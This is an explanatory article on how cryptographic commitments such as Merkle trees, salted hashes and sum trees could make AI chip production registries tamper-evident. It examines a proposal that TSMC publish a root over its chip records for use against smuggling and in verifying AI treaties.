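# Cryptographic commitments for AI chip registries

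## How a published hash can vouch for a secret list of chips

An AI chip registry is a list of the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Each chip has its own identifier, and some versions also list its owner and location. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would record every chip transfer in an auditable ledger. They thought a registry could be fairly complete because few companies can make these chips, and building a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art would be very hard.

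One proposed use of a chip registry is tracing smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators have uncovered. With a registry, an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country could look up its identifier and learn who last had it lawfully.

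The other use is checking an international agreement on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which each country would declare every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each country would include serial numbers or other identifiers where they exist, and update its declaration at least every 90 days. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that inspectors would do better to follow chips than to hunt for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect, developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites, and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. Since each country writes its own declaration, the other side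 needs an independent list of the chips that exist to find out what was left off.

The obvious source for such a list is the chipmaker's production record, but relying on it poses problems for both uses. A chipmaker has commercial reasons to keep the record secret, because it would show competitors how many chips the company makes. But as long as the record sits in a private database, an employee or a government with leverage can edit it without outsiders noticing. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs), makes most of the world's AI chips. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, the blogger nacicankaya proposed as a remedy that TSMC publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its record and keep the record itself secret.

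### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint is a hash, the output of a function that turns any piece of data, whether one serial number or a database of millions, into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one.

The only feasible way to work back from the hash to the data is to guess the data and hash the guess. No one knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash either. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but finding one by brute force takes around 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years.

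A commitment puts these properties to work. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe it as a way to commit to a message without revealing it, so that its maker can "open" it later, for instance to a regulator. Write m for the message and r for a random value that the maker keeps secret. The scheme then has two operations:

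- Commit(m, r) produces a value C, which the maker publishes.
- Open(C, m, r) is the check that anyone can run once the maker reveals m and r. It accepts if Commit(m, r) equals C and rejects otherwise.

The scheme is *binding* if the maker cannot find two different messages m and m′, with random values r and r′, such that Open(C, m, r) and Open(C, m′, r′) both accept. It is *hiding* if an outsider who holds C, and knows that the message is one of two candidates, can do no better than guess at random which it is. With a hash function H, the usual construction is Commit(m, r) = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by". Chip identifiers follow a pattern, so without the random value, or salt, anyone could guess an identifier and check it against C.

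No scheme can give both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If C reveals nothing about the message, then every possible message has some r that produces C, and a maker with unlimited power could find an r that fits a different message. Hash commitments rely on the limits of real computers for both properties.

In a chip registry, the record keeper (whoever holds the list and publishes its fingerprints) is the party with a motive to break the binding. Its best chance is before publication, when it can look for any two lists that share a hash, publish that hash, and decide later which list to reveal. Once it has published the hash of an honest list, it has to find another list with that same hash, which takes around 2^256 attempts by brute force.

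### A tree over eight chips

If a keeper hashed its entire list at once, it could later prove that one chip was on the list only by revealing all the others. With a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, the keeper avoids this by hashing each record separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a three-digit toy hash and eight chips, with the identifiers 204, 317, 388, 451, 529, 612, 745 and 872. The hash of a record is found by multiplying the identifier by 73, adding 29 and keeping the last three digits. Chip 204 gives 14,921, so its hash is 921, and chip 317's hash is 170. Two hashes are combined by multiplying the left one by 37 and the right one by 59, adding the two products and 11, and keeping the last three digits. The first pair gives 37 × 921 +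 59 × 170 + 11 = 44,118, so their combined hash is 118. The middle column of the table shows the results up to the root.

| Level | Original list | After 529 becomes 531 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | 204, 317, 388, 451, 529, 612, 745, 872 | 204, 317, 388, 451, **531**, 612, 745, 872 |
| Leaves (hashes of single records) | 921, 170, 353, 952, 646, 705, 414, 685 | 921, 170, 353, 952, **792**, 705, 414, 685 |
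| Hashes of two leaves | 118, 240, 508, 744 | 118, 240, **910**, 744 |
| Hashes of four leaves | 537, 703 | 537, **577** |
| Root | 357 | **923** |

If the leaves are h₁ to h₈, then h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and the root is H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈). The keeper publishes only the root, 357.

Suppose customs officers later find chip 529 in a warehouse and want to know whether it was on the list. The keeper gives them an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: 705 (the leaf beside it), 744 (the neighbouring pair) and 537 (the other half of the tree). The officers hash 529 themselves and get 646. They combine 646 with 705 to get 508, then 508 with 744 to get 703, then 537 with 703 to get 357. That matches the published root, so the chip was on the list. With a real hash function and salted records, the officers would learn nothing from the proof about the identifiers of the other seven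 chips.

The right-hand column shows what happens if the keeper later changes 529 to 531. The leaf changes, and so does every hash on the path from it to the root. Anyone who wrote down 357 will notice that the new list gives 923.

The toy hash also shows why the choice of hash function matters. If a keeper changes 529 to 531 and 612 to 526, the result is still 357, because the second change cancels the first. The keeper can find that second change with a few lines of school arithmetic, so the toy tree is not binding. Nobody knows how to find a cancelling change for SHA-256.

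Real systems, like the toy, use separate rules for hashing records and pairs. If the rule were the same, a cheat could pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as a record. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates, prevents this by putting one byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair.

Doubling the list adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a list of n records needs log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For 1,048,576 records (2^20), that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A plain list of the record hashes would take about 33 megabytes. For a list as long as the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, the proof would need 19 hashes. The root is 32 bytes for a list of any length. Because a foundry keeps making new chips, it would publish a new root for each batch or for the growing list.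 If it used a growing list, it would also publish a consistency proof, which shows that the earlier records are still there unchanged.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof and truthful

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a central registry of chips that is "tamper-proof", which strictly means that nobody can change it. A published root only makes the registry tamper-evident, meaning that people can change it but others will find out. The keeper of the eight-chip list can overwrite 529 at any time, but the altered list will not fit 357.

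People can detect a change to the list only if someone outside the keeper's control has kept the old root and someone obtains the list, or the disputed record, and checks it against that root. They also need to have seen the same root as everyone else, because a keeper could try to show different roots to different people (a split view).

A mismatch at the root also does not show which record changed. To find it, an auditor must have kept the lower hashes. The auditor can then follow a single change down the tree, choosing the half that does not match at each level, and reach the altered record among a million in 20 steps. The auditor still cannot recover the original entry from its salted hash, so a registry that people mean to rely on also needs a sealed backup in case the keeper destroys the old record.

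The mathematics cannot show whether a record is truthful, meaning that it was right when its keeper made it. If a foundry makes nine chips and lists eight, the root will still match the list of eight. nacicankaya calls this case "somewhat contrived" because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments much wanted any, and to pressure TSMC into leaving them off the list without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. That argument seems fair for chips made years ago, but it is weaker for chips that TSMC has yet to make, because a government that expects a treaty has a reason to keep some chips off the list from the start.

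Checking whether the list is truthful requires evidence from outside it. Sastry and colleagues think factories are unlikely to report less than they produce, but they mention that under-reporting could be caught by instruments on the manufacturing equipment or by a search for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

### Who wants what from the record

A commitment's practical value depends on three parties with different interests: the record keeper, the government with power over it, and the chip's owner.

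The record keeper may be a foundry, a chip designer or a public agency. A company wants to protect its trade secrets and its customers, and it may also want to hide a sale. A commitment lets it keep its records secret but prevents it from later changing the record of that sale without detection. A commitment also helps an honest keeper, because if somebody accuses it of doctoring its records, it can open the old commitment and show that they still match.

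The government with power over the keeper may want an accurate record of chips that go to its rivals and a less accurate one of chips that go to its own military. If it orders the keeper to rewrite an entry, foreigners who already hold the root can detect the change. The root is little help if the government orders the keeper not to open the commitment, because opening a record requires the salt and the neighbouring hashes, which outsiders do not have. They would see the refusal but would have to guess what it meant.

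A chip's owner wants to show that it acquired the chip lawfully, but probably does not want every government to know where the chip is. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse a chip registry, and whether small users could be exempt. An owner could depend less on the registry's keeper by asking for the chip's record, salt and inclusion proof at the time of sale. With these, it could prove that the chip was on the list even if the keeper later denied it. A smuggler would have no reason to keep this proof, because it would prefer that the record disappear.

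## The proposal that TSMC commit to its production records

nacicankaya wants TSMC to gather the identifiers of the AI chips it has made over the last few years, build a Merkle tree over them and publish the root. Whenever TSMC adds a batch of new chips, it would publish a new root without revealing how many chips the batch contains. TSMC could later disclose some of the identifiers to inspectors with security clearance, although nacicankaya does not explain who would employ the inspectors or what would oblige TSMC to cooperate.

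nacicankaya probably wrote the post between December 2025 and April 2026. It discusses a smuggling network that US authorities shut down in December 2025 and a theft case at TSMC from the previous summer, but not the verdicts that a Taiwanese court gave in that case in April 2026.

nacicankaya thinks TSMC is well placed to provide an independent count of chips because the United States and China would each distrust one from a company that the other controls. China may not regard TSMC as neutral, though, since the company follows American export rules. The record would also leave out chips from other foundries, such as SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips in China.

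### How a die gets its identifier

The identifier nacicankaya has in mind is the electronic chip ID (ECID), a number stored on the die, the piece of silicon that is packaged to make a chip. An ECID typically encodes the die's lot (a group of wafers that go through the factory together), its wafer number within the lot, and its position on the wafer. For example, an ECID might stand for lot 48213, wafer 5, column 4, row 7. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineering association IEEE, also includes the manufacturing location. Each ECID is unique because two dies cannot come from the same spot on the same wafer.

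According to nacicankaya, the die receives its number during wafer test, while it is still at the foundry. A machine touches probes to the die, checks that it works, and then writes the number by blowing some of the die's fuses, which are tiny links in the circuit. Each fuse usually stores one bit, for example 0 if it is intact and 1 if it is blown.

IEEE-USA explains that a company can extend the ECID with the chip's speed and temperature grade, which it stores during grading. If the company grades its chips after packaging, it can't write those fields until that stage, which may take place in another firm's factory.

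To read the number, an inspector connects an adapter to the chip's test access port, a set of four or five pins that engineers use to test circuit boards. The inspector sends in an instruction called ECIDCODE one bit at a time, and the chip's test logic connects the register holding the ECID to the output pin. The number then comes out bit by bit as the adapter supplies clock pulses. The inspector does not have to open the package, and IEEE-USA put the price of a suitable reader at under $250.

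nacicankaya calls the ECID an industry standard and cites IEEE 1149.1-2013, the 2013 revision of the standard for this port. In that revision, IEEE (2013) introduced both the ECIDCODE instruction and its register as optional features, and it describes the use of any of its standards as "wholly voluntary". A chip can therefore comply with the standard and have no ECID. It may have only the older IDCODE, which consists of a manufacturer code, a part number and a version. IDCODE is the same for every chip of a given model, so it cannot tell one H100 from another.

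Adoption of the 2013 revision seems to have been slow. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group behind it, told IEEE-USA that most digital chips could have an ECID with grading data within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. Clark also ran Intellitech, which sells testing technology. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) reported that Intellitech and a memory designer, Sidense, were offering chip designers an add-on that gives each die an ECID. In a later blog post, ASSET InterTech, another supplier of test tools, still described the 2001 version as the most widely deployed and asked why the 2013 revision had taken so long to catch on.

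AI chips may still have identifiers of this kind. A designer can store a die's number in fuses and read it with a private instruction, which the standard allows. An outside inspector would then need the designer's documentation. The inspector might also need the designer's help to unlock the port, which may be locked because the same pins give low-level access to the rest of the chip. nacicankaya does not name an AI chip with an ECID that outsiders can read.

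### Whether a smuggler could change it

Nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically, so nacicankaya concludes that an attacker could corrupt an ECID by blowing more fuses but could not set it to an arbitrary value without rebuilding the circuit. Rebuilding it would require stripping away the package and reworking the bare die with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. The attacker would then have to repackage the die, and a laboratory might recognise the new package from its bonds, materials and surface damage. Traces of the acid used to open the old package might also remain, although nacicankaya says he found no published work demonstrating this way of detecting tampering.

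*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), a paper on fake memory chips, describes ECID-based protection as "susceptible to tampering". The two assessments may be compatible, because a smuggler does not need a specific new number, only one that sends investigators to the wrong buyer. The structure of an ECID makes such numbers easier to reach. In binary, wafer 5 is 00101 and wafer 7 is 00111, so blowing one fuse turns the first into the second. Lots commonly hold 25 wafers, so the altered number will usually belong to a real die, at column 4, row 7 of wafer 7, that went to somebody else.

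This trick requires a way to blow fuses in a finished chip. A designer can easily block it by locking the fuses after testing, or by storing every bit next to its opposite, so that 0 becomes 01 and 1 becomes 10. Blowing an extra fuse then produces the pair 11, which never occurs in a valid number. nacicankaya does not discuss whether AI chips have either protection. Without one, investigators might discover the change only if they read both chips and found the same number.

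### Whether TSMC has the record

nacicankaya's title asserts that TSMC "most definitely" has a record of all the AI chips it made. In the post itself he writes that it has one "in all likelihood", and that he would be surprised if it did not use ECIDs or its own identifiers to track manufacturing. He cites no TSMC document, so the central premise of the proposal is an inference from how chip factories normally work.

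The inference is reasonable for wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* notes that manufacturers have long marked wafers with laser-scribed IDs. A foundry also has a commercial reason to trace individual dies, because knowing where on the wafer the faulty ones came from helps engineers increase the share that work. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* lists this among the benefits of die-level traceability, but adds that the identifiers would need "some compilation and controlled disclosure" before equipment makers could use them to fingerprint boards and systems. *Silicon provenance*, from the industry association SEMI, presents a speaker's recommendation that every major manufacturing step leave an immutable record. That is a goal for the industry and does not show that TSMC's existing records meet it.

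Several companies may also each hold part of the information about one chip. The designer, such as Nvidia, decides whether its chip has an ECID and what goes into it. The foundry or a separate test company then runs the tests and blows the fuses. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes test databases that hold the results for each wafer, and whoever runs the tests would have the first copy. The designer would probably want a copy too, to trace chips that customers return as faulty.

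TSMC might be able to reconstruct the identifiers even if it never saved the fuse values. If an ECID contains only the lot, wafer and position, TSMC can list every possible ECID from its history of lots and the layout of each wafer. For example, a lot of 25 wafers with 60 large dies each has 1,500 positions. If 45 dies per wafer pass their tests, 1,125 dies can become chips and the other 375 are scrap. Without the test results, the list would include those 375 dies, and inspectors would look for chips that never existed.

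Packaging complicates the count further, because some AI processors contain two or more processor dies. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) proposes a shared ledger in which makers register every chip or chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others). Makers would identify each one by its ECID or by a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random variations in manufacturing. TSMC would need a similar way to link dies to packages before its list could show how many finished processors exist, because its wafer history alone would give only an upper limit.

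It would help if Nvidia committed to its own list at the same time. Inspectors could later ask both companies to open the entries for the same lot and check that they match. Anyone who wanted to hide a chip would have to remove it from both lists before publication. TSMC and Nvidia could also state now whether their AI chips have ECIDs and which of them keeps the list.

### Following a chip after it leaves the factory

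A production record does not show where a chip went next. To track that, nacicankaya points to a 2019 paper by Yuqiao Zhang and Ujjwal Guin, *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling*. In his summary, each company in the supply chain signs the ECID along with a record of the handoff. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. If company A passes chip x to company B, it signs the statement "x went to B", and B signs a similar statement when it sells the chip to C. An investigator who finds the chip can follow the signatures to the last company that lawfully received it.

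Zhang and Guin were trying to solve a different problem. *Robust Solutions for Enabling Trust in Digital Circuits* (Zhang, 2022) describes what appears to be the same system, which is meant to detect old chips that counterfeiters sell as new. These recycled chips account for almost 80% of reported counterfeit incidents, according to Zhang. Each chip's package carries a small radio tag that any authorised company can check with a commercial reader. The firm that builds the chip into a product verifies the signatures from all the earlier stages, then compares the chip's operating frequency with the value that the manufacturer stored. Wear slows a chip down, so a mismatch reveals that the chip has been used.

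All of this assumes the final buyer wants to know the truth. Someone who knowingly buys smuggled AI chips can peel off the tag, and a dishonest distributor can sign a chip over to a shell company or stop signing. Signatures over the ECID would be harder to discard than a tag if the companies also record them in a registry outside the smuggler's control. An investigator could then at least identify the last company that signed for the chip and ask what happened to the chip.

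Hardware-security researchers also trust foundries less than nacicankaya does. Zhang lists overproduction, in which a factory makes more chips than the designer ordered, as a recognised type of counterfeiting. A foundry that overproduced would have its own reason to leave the extra chips off the list.

### Publishing before anyone disputes the record

nacicankaya's case for acting soon is that people will believe a root more readily if TSMC published it before they had anything to argue about. Suppose that in 2030 the United States accuses China of hiding 200,000 chips, and TSMC opens its records to help settle the matter. If TSMC has only just published the root, China can reply that Washington pressed the company to add chips to the list. If the root dates from 2026, China has to argue that somebody falsified the list four years before the accusation. That is possible, but it requires a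 forger with a good deal of foresight.

This argument is stronger for a future treaty than for smuggling, where the dispute has already started. People have had a motive to tamper with records of restricted chips since the export controls began in 2022, and a root that TSMC publishes today cannot reveal a change made in 2023. To check older entries, investigators would have to compare TSMC's list with records elsewhere, such as the designer's orders and the packaging company's invoices. Each month of delay adds chips whose records have spent time in an editable database with no root to check them against.

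A drawback of publishing early is that honest mistakes go into the record too. If TSMC later finds that it entered a lot twice, it cannot quietly delete the duplicate and would have to add a correction in a later batch.

### What the insider cases show

To show that somebody might tamper with the record, nacicankaya cites the detention of three people in the summer of 2025 over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, an advanced manufacturing technology. According to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors investigated between 25 and 28 July and indicted the three suspects in August.

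The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. According to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, from August 2023 he asked former colleagues to open internal data on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone. Another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database he wanted, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who did not know his purpose. He photographed confidential data between May 2024 and June 2025 and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

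In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other TSMC engineers to three and two. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July. AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports that the judge found Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance".

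nacicankaya reasons that insiders who can photograph process secrets can "potentially" tamper with production records as well. The court case involved copying, however, and copying requires only permission to read. To alter a production record, an insider needs permission to write to the database, and may also have to alter the test files, shipping papers and invoices that refer to the same wafers. The borrowed login is the detail that helps nacicankaya most, since the same method could give an insider the write access of a colleague who has it. The timing helps him too. Chen Li-ming's requests began almost two years before TSMC reported the case, so a patient insider might have had a long time to work.

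A newer case comes closer to the state-backed insider that nacicankaya worries about. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reported in July that prosecutors had charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents. The prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that four former employees were indicted in what seems to be the same case. These are still allegations, and they again concern theft. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* does consider insiders who falsify chip test data, but as a threat to guard against, and it suggests comparing databases to catch them.

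A smuggler would also have little obvious reason to bribe someone at TSMC. nacicankaya imagines an employee who edits inventory databases to hide which chips were diverted, but smugglers usually divert chips further along the supply chain, in sales that TSMC's production record would not contain. Erasing a chip from that record could even make it more suspicious, because investigators would be holding a chip that TSMC had no record of making. A government trying to hide tens of thousands of chips from a treaty partner would have more to gain from changing the total. The insider risk is therefore a better argument for using the record to verify treaties than for using it to investigate smuggling.

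### What the commitment would cost

nacicankaya says the commitment "costs practically nothing", but he does not give an estimate. For the computation he is clearly right. If TSMC had ten million dies to record, the tree would need about 20 million hashes, and a computer that calculates a million hashes per second would finish in 20 seconds. TSMC would also need salts, which nacicankaya does not mention, but a separate 32-byte salt for every die would take up only 320 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

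Preparing the list would take more work. Someone would have to collect several years of data from TSMC's factories and any outside test companies, put it into one format, remove the dies that failed, and check the result before committing to the root, since the list can't be changed afterward. TSMC would then have to guard the salts for as long as anyone might want a record opened, which could be decades. TSMC's customers would probably want a say too, since the number of chips it makes for Nvidia, for example, is confidential to both companies.

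The project would be cheap for TSMC, one of the world's most valuable companies. TSMC may worry more that once it publishes a root, every government will know that a matching list exists and that TSMC is the company to ask for it. A customer that values secrecy might prefer that TSMC never start the project.

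## What goes into a batch, and how its contents stay secret

nacicankaya does not give a format for TSMC's records or for the hashes over them, so the following design is only an illustration of how a foundry could do it. Suppose a foundry makes a batch from one lot of 25 wafers, and 1,125 of the dies have passed their tests. It writes a record with six fields for each of those dies:

| Field | Example |
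|---|---|
| Record type | Chip |
| ECID | Lot 48213, wafer 05, column 04, row 07 |
| Model | The designer's product code |
| Test date | 14 March 2026 |
| Sent to | Name of the packaging company |
| Computing power | 10 units |

The foundry has to give every field a fixed width. If it simply ran the digits together, wafer 1, column 12 and wafer 11, column 2 would both come out as 112, and the foundry could later claim that the record belonged to either die.

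### From record to root and back

For each record, the foundry generates a salt, a secret random value of 32 bytes, and computes the leaf:

leaf = H(salt ‖ record)

It then shuffles the 1,125 leaves, adds filler leaves to reach 2,048, and hashes them in pairs until one root remains. It publishes the root and keeps everything else private.

The foundry shuffles the leaves because an inclusion proof shows a leaf's position in the tree. If the leaves were in wafer order, an inspector who opened the last die of wafer 12 could work out how many dies had passed on the first twelve wafers.

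Suppose an inspector finds one of these chips in a data centre two years later. The inspector reads the chip's ECID and asks the foundry for its record. The foundry hands over the record, the salt and 11 hashes totalling 352 bytes. The inspector checks them against the root from 2026, as the customs officers did with chip 529. If they match the root, and the record's ECID matches the chip's, the inspector knows that the foundry listed this chip in 2026 and can see where the foundry said it sent the die.

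The inspector can also pass this proof to other people, and anyone who has the root can check it. The foundry therefore could not dismiss a leaked opening as a forgery, as it could a leaked spreadsheet. This is a reason to reveal as little as possible at each inspection.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a warhead-tracking design that can open only part of a record. The design hashes each field with its own random value, then builds a small Merkle tree over the fields and uses its root as the commitment to the record. If the foundry did the same, adding two empty fields to make eight, it could open the ECID and keep the packaging company secret. The proof would need three more hashes, for a total of 14. Perry and Zhukov's prototype took an average of 157 milliseconds to commit to a record, so a batch of 1,125 would take about three minutes.

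### Why the identifiers need a salt

Without salts, an attacker could easily find the ECIDs by guessing, because there are so few possibilities. Readly (2024) lists Nvidia's H100 die at 814 square millimetres, and about 60 dies that large fit on a standard wafer. If the attacker can narrow the lot number down to 10,000 possibilities, there are 10,000 lots × 25 wafers × 60 dies, or about 15 million candidates.

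A security firm measured Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, at 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, according to *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* in Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the card would hash all 15 million candidates in about half a millisecond. The H200, an AI chip of the kind a registry would list, reached 15.1 billion hashes per second and would need about one millisecond.

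Real attacks run more slowly than benchmarks, but the difference doesn't help the foundry much. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues found in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* that one popular cracking program reached only about 2% of its benchmark speed when guessing phone numbers. Even at that speed, around 56 million hashes per second on an older gaming card, an attacker could try every possible ECID in under a third of a second.

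Adding more fields to the record doesn't help much either. If the attacker also had to guess among 20 models and 1,000 test dates, there would be 300 billion candidates, and the RTX 5090 could hash them in about 11 seconds at its benchmark speed.

The attacker needs a leaf to compare guesses with. The foundry publishes only the root, but every inclusion proof contains the leaf next to the one the foundry opened. The second hash in the proof covers two more leaves. If those leaves were unsalted ECIDs, there would be 225 trillion possible pairs, and one gaming card could try them all in a few hours. Each inspection could therefore expose three chips that the inspector had not asked about.

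New York City's taxi regulator made this mistake with a list of about the same size. It released records of more than 173 million taxi trips and replaced the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' medallion numbers with their hashes. Pandurangan, a software engineer, noticed that the code for one suspiciously busy driver was the hash of the character 0. He counted about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million medallion numbers, and hashed all 22 million in under two minutes. He had restored the numbers in the whole dataset within an hour, using about ten rented computers. Other public lists linked the licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could have worked out a driver's income or guessed where the driver lived.

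Phone numbers are harder to guess because there are more of them, but Hagen and colleagues recovered those too. They listed the roughly 118 billion mobile numbers that people could register with a messaging service, almost 8,000 times the 15 million ECIDs. A single gaming graphics card hashed the whole list with SHA-256 in about 300 seconds. It took about 65 seconds with SHA-1, an older hash function that the messaging service Signal had used to match users' contacts.

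A forensic institute in Beijing has used the same weakness against real people. Apple's AirDrop, which sends files between nearby devices, kept hashes of senders' phone numbers and email addresses in the receiving device's log. In January 2024, the institute reported that it had recovered the numbers and addresses and identified people who sent "inappropriate information". The logs held only 40 bits of each hash, but shortening the hashes did not protect the senders. In 2019, the research project PrivateDrop had warned Apple about AirDrop's use of hashes. Staff at the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, reject companies' claims that hashing makes personal data anonymous.

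With a secret salt, the attacker has to guess the salt as well as the ECID. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), a paper on counting people through their phones, estimates that a million gaming cards would take about 6 × 10^53 years to try every 256-bit value.

Every record needs its own salt. If the foundry used one salt for the whole batch, it would have to reveal that salt the first time it opened a record. The inspector could then guess the neighbouring leaves as easily as if they were unsalted.

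### One key for all the salts

The foundry could generate millions of salts separately, but it can also derive them all from one secret key. Perry and Zhukov do this with a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input and produces a value that looks random to anyone without the key. For a chip registry, the rule could be:

salt = PRF(key, batch number, position in the tree)

When the foundry opens a record, it reveals that record's salt but keeps the key secret. Knowing that salt doesn't help anyone calculate the key or the other salts.

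The main benefit is that a single 32-byte key is easier to protect and back up than millions of salts. The foundry could print it on a sheet of paper and put copies in several safes.

If the key leaks, the records are no longer secret. An attacker with an old inclusion proof can read the neighbouring leaf's position from it, calculate that leaf's salt, and guess the ECID as before. Someone who has copied all the leaves could recover the entire batch. The foundry can't repair this by choosing a new key, because it can't recall the proofs people already have. It can limit the damage in advance by generating an independent key for every batch.

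Anyone with a leaked key could learn which chips the foundry made but could not change the list. The roots are already public, and finding a different record that matches one of them is as hard as it was before the leak.

If the foundry loses the key and has no copy of the salts, it can no longer open any record. Its database may still be accurate, but nobody can check it against the roots. Only owners who kept proofs for their own chips can show that those chips were on the list. Everyone else has to trust the foundry, and they can't tell whether it lost the key or destroyed it on purpose.

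Secret sharing reduces both risks. The foundry splits the key into, say, five shares, so that any three can rebuild the key but any two reveal nothing about it. It could give the shares to custodians in different countries. A single fire or theft would then neither destroy the key nor expose it, but three custodians who conspired could read the records without the foundry's permission.

### Hiding how many chips there are

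Salts hide the contents of the records but not their number. In the example, the proof contains 11 hashes, so if the foundry pads its trees only to the next power of two, an inspector can tell that the batch has between 1,025 and 2,048 records. If a proof from the next batch contains 12 hashes, that batch has more than 2,048 records. Some systems reveal more, such as web certificate logs, which publish the exact number of records with each root.

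The foundry could keep the size of each batch secret, as nacicankaya wants, by padding every batch to the same number of leaves, for example 1,048,576. Proofs would then be 20 hashes long whether a batch had 1,125 chips or 900,000, and the larger tree would still take only seconds to build. The foundry would need to choose a size larger than any batch it expected to make, because splitting a batch in two would reveal that it had exceeded that size.

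The filler leaves should be commitments to the word "empty", each with its own salt:

filler = H(salt ‖ "empty")

Outsiders cannot tell filler leaves from real ones without the salts. Random numbers would look the same, but the foundry could not later prove that they were empty. With salted filler, the foundry can prove the size of a batch to a trusted auditor by opening every leaf and showing which ones are empty.

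The identifiers can reveal production figures even with padding. Suppose a foundry numbers its lots in sequence, and inspectors find a chip made in January from lot 48213 and one made in June from lot 49013. They can infer that the foundry started about 800 lots in between, or 1.2 million dies if each lot had 25 wafers of 60 dies each. Allied statisticians similarly estimated German tank production from serial numbers during the Second World War. The foundry can't prevent this inference by changing the tree, because anyone who has the two chips can read their ECIDs.

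A drawback of padding is that outsiders can't tell from the root how many chips a batch contains. A foundry that made 100,000 chips could commit to all of them or only half, and the two trees would look the same. Padding also makes duplicates easier to hide. The foundry could include two records for one die, each with a different destination, and later open whichever one suited it. Messaging services prevent such duplicates in their directories of encryption keys by giving every identifier a single place in the tree.

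### A tree that also commits to a total

For a treaty, the total may matter more than any single record, since a country that declares 100,000 chips wants the other side to believe it has no more. A Merkle sum tree includes this total in its root. Gregory Maxwell and Peter Todd designed one for cryptocurrency exchanges to prove how much they owed their customers. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reviews this design and later ones.

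Each node in a sum tree has a number as well as a hash. In a leaf, the number could be the chip's computing power. In a node above two others, it is the sum of their numbers, and the hash covers both numbers and both hashes:

- total = total_left + total_right
- hash = H(total_left ‖ hash_left ‖ total_right ‖ hash_right)

To count chips instead, the foundry would give every real chip a 1 and every filler leaf a 0.

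In this example, a batch has three chips, A, B and C, and one filler leaf, D. A and B are the same model, with 10 units of computing power each, and C is a newer model with 25 units. The middle column shows the honest totals.

| Level | Honest tree | With a negative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves A, B, C, D | 10, 10, 25, 0 | 10, 10, 25, **−25** |
| Pairs AB and CD | 20, 25 | 20, **0** |
| Root | 45 | **20** |

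The foundry publishes the root's hash along with the total, 45. To open A, it hands over A's record and salt, the number and hash of B, and the number and hash of CD. The inspector adds 10 and 10 to get 20, then 20 and 25 to get 45, and checks the hashes along the way. If the foundry had left A's computing power out of the total, these sums would not match the published total.

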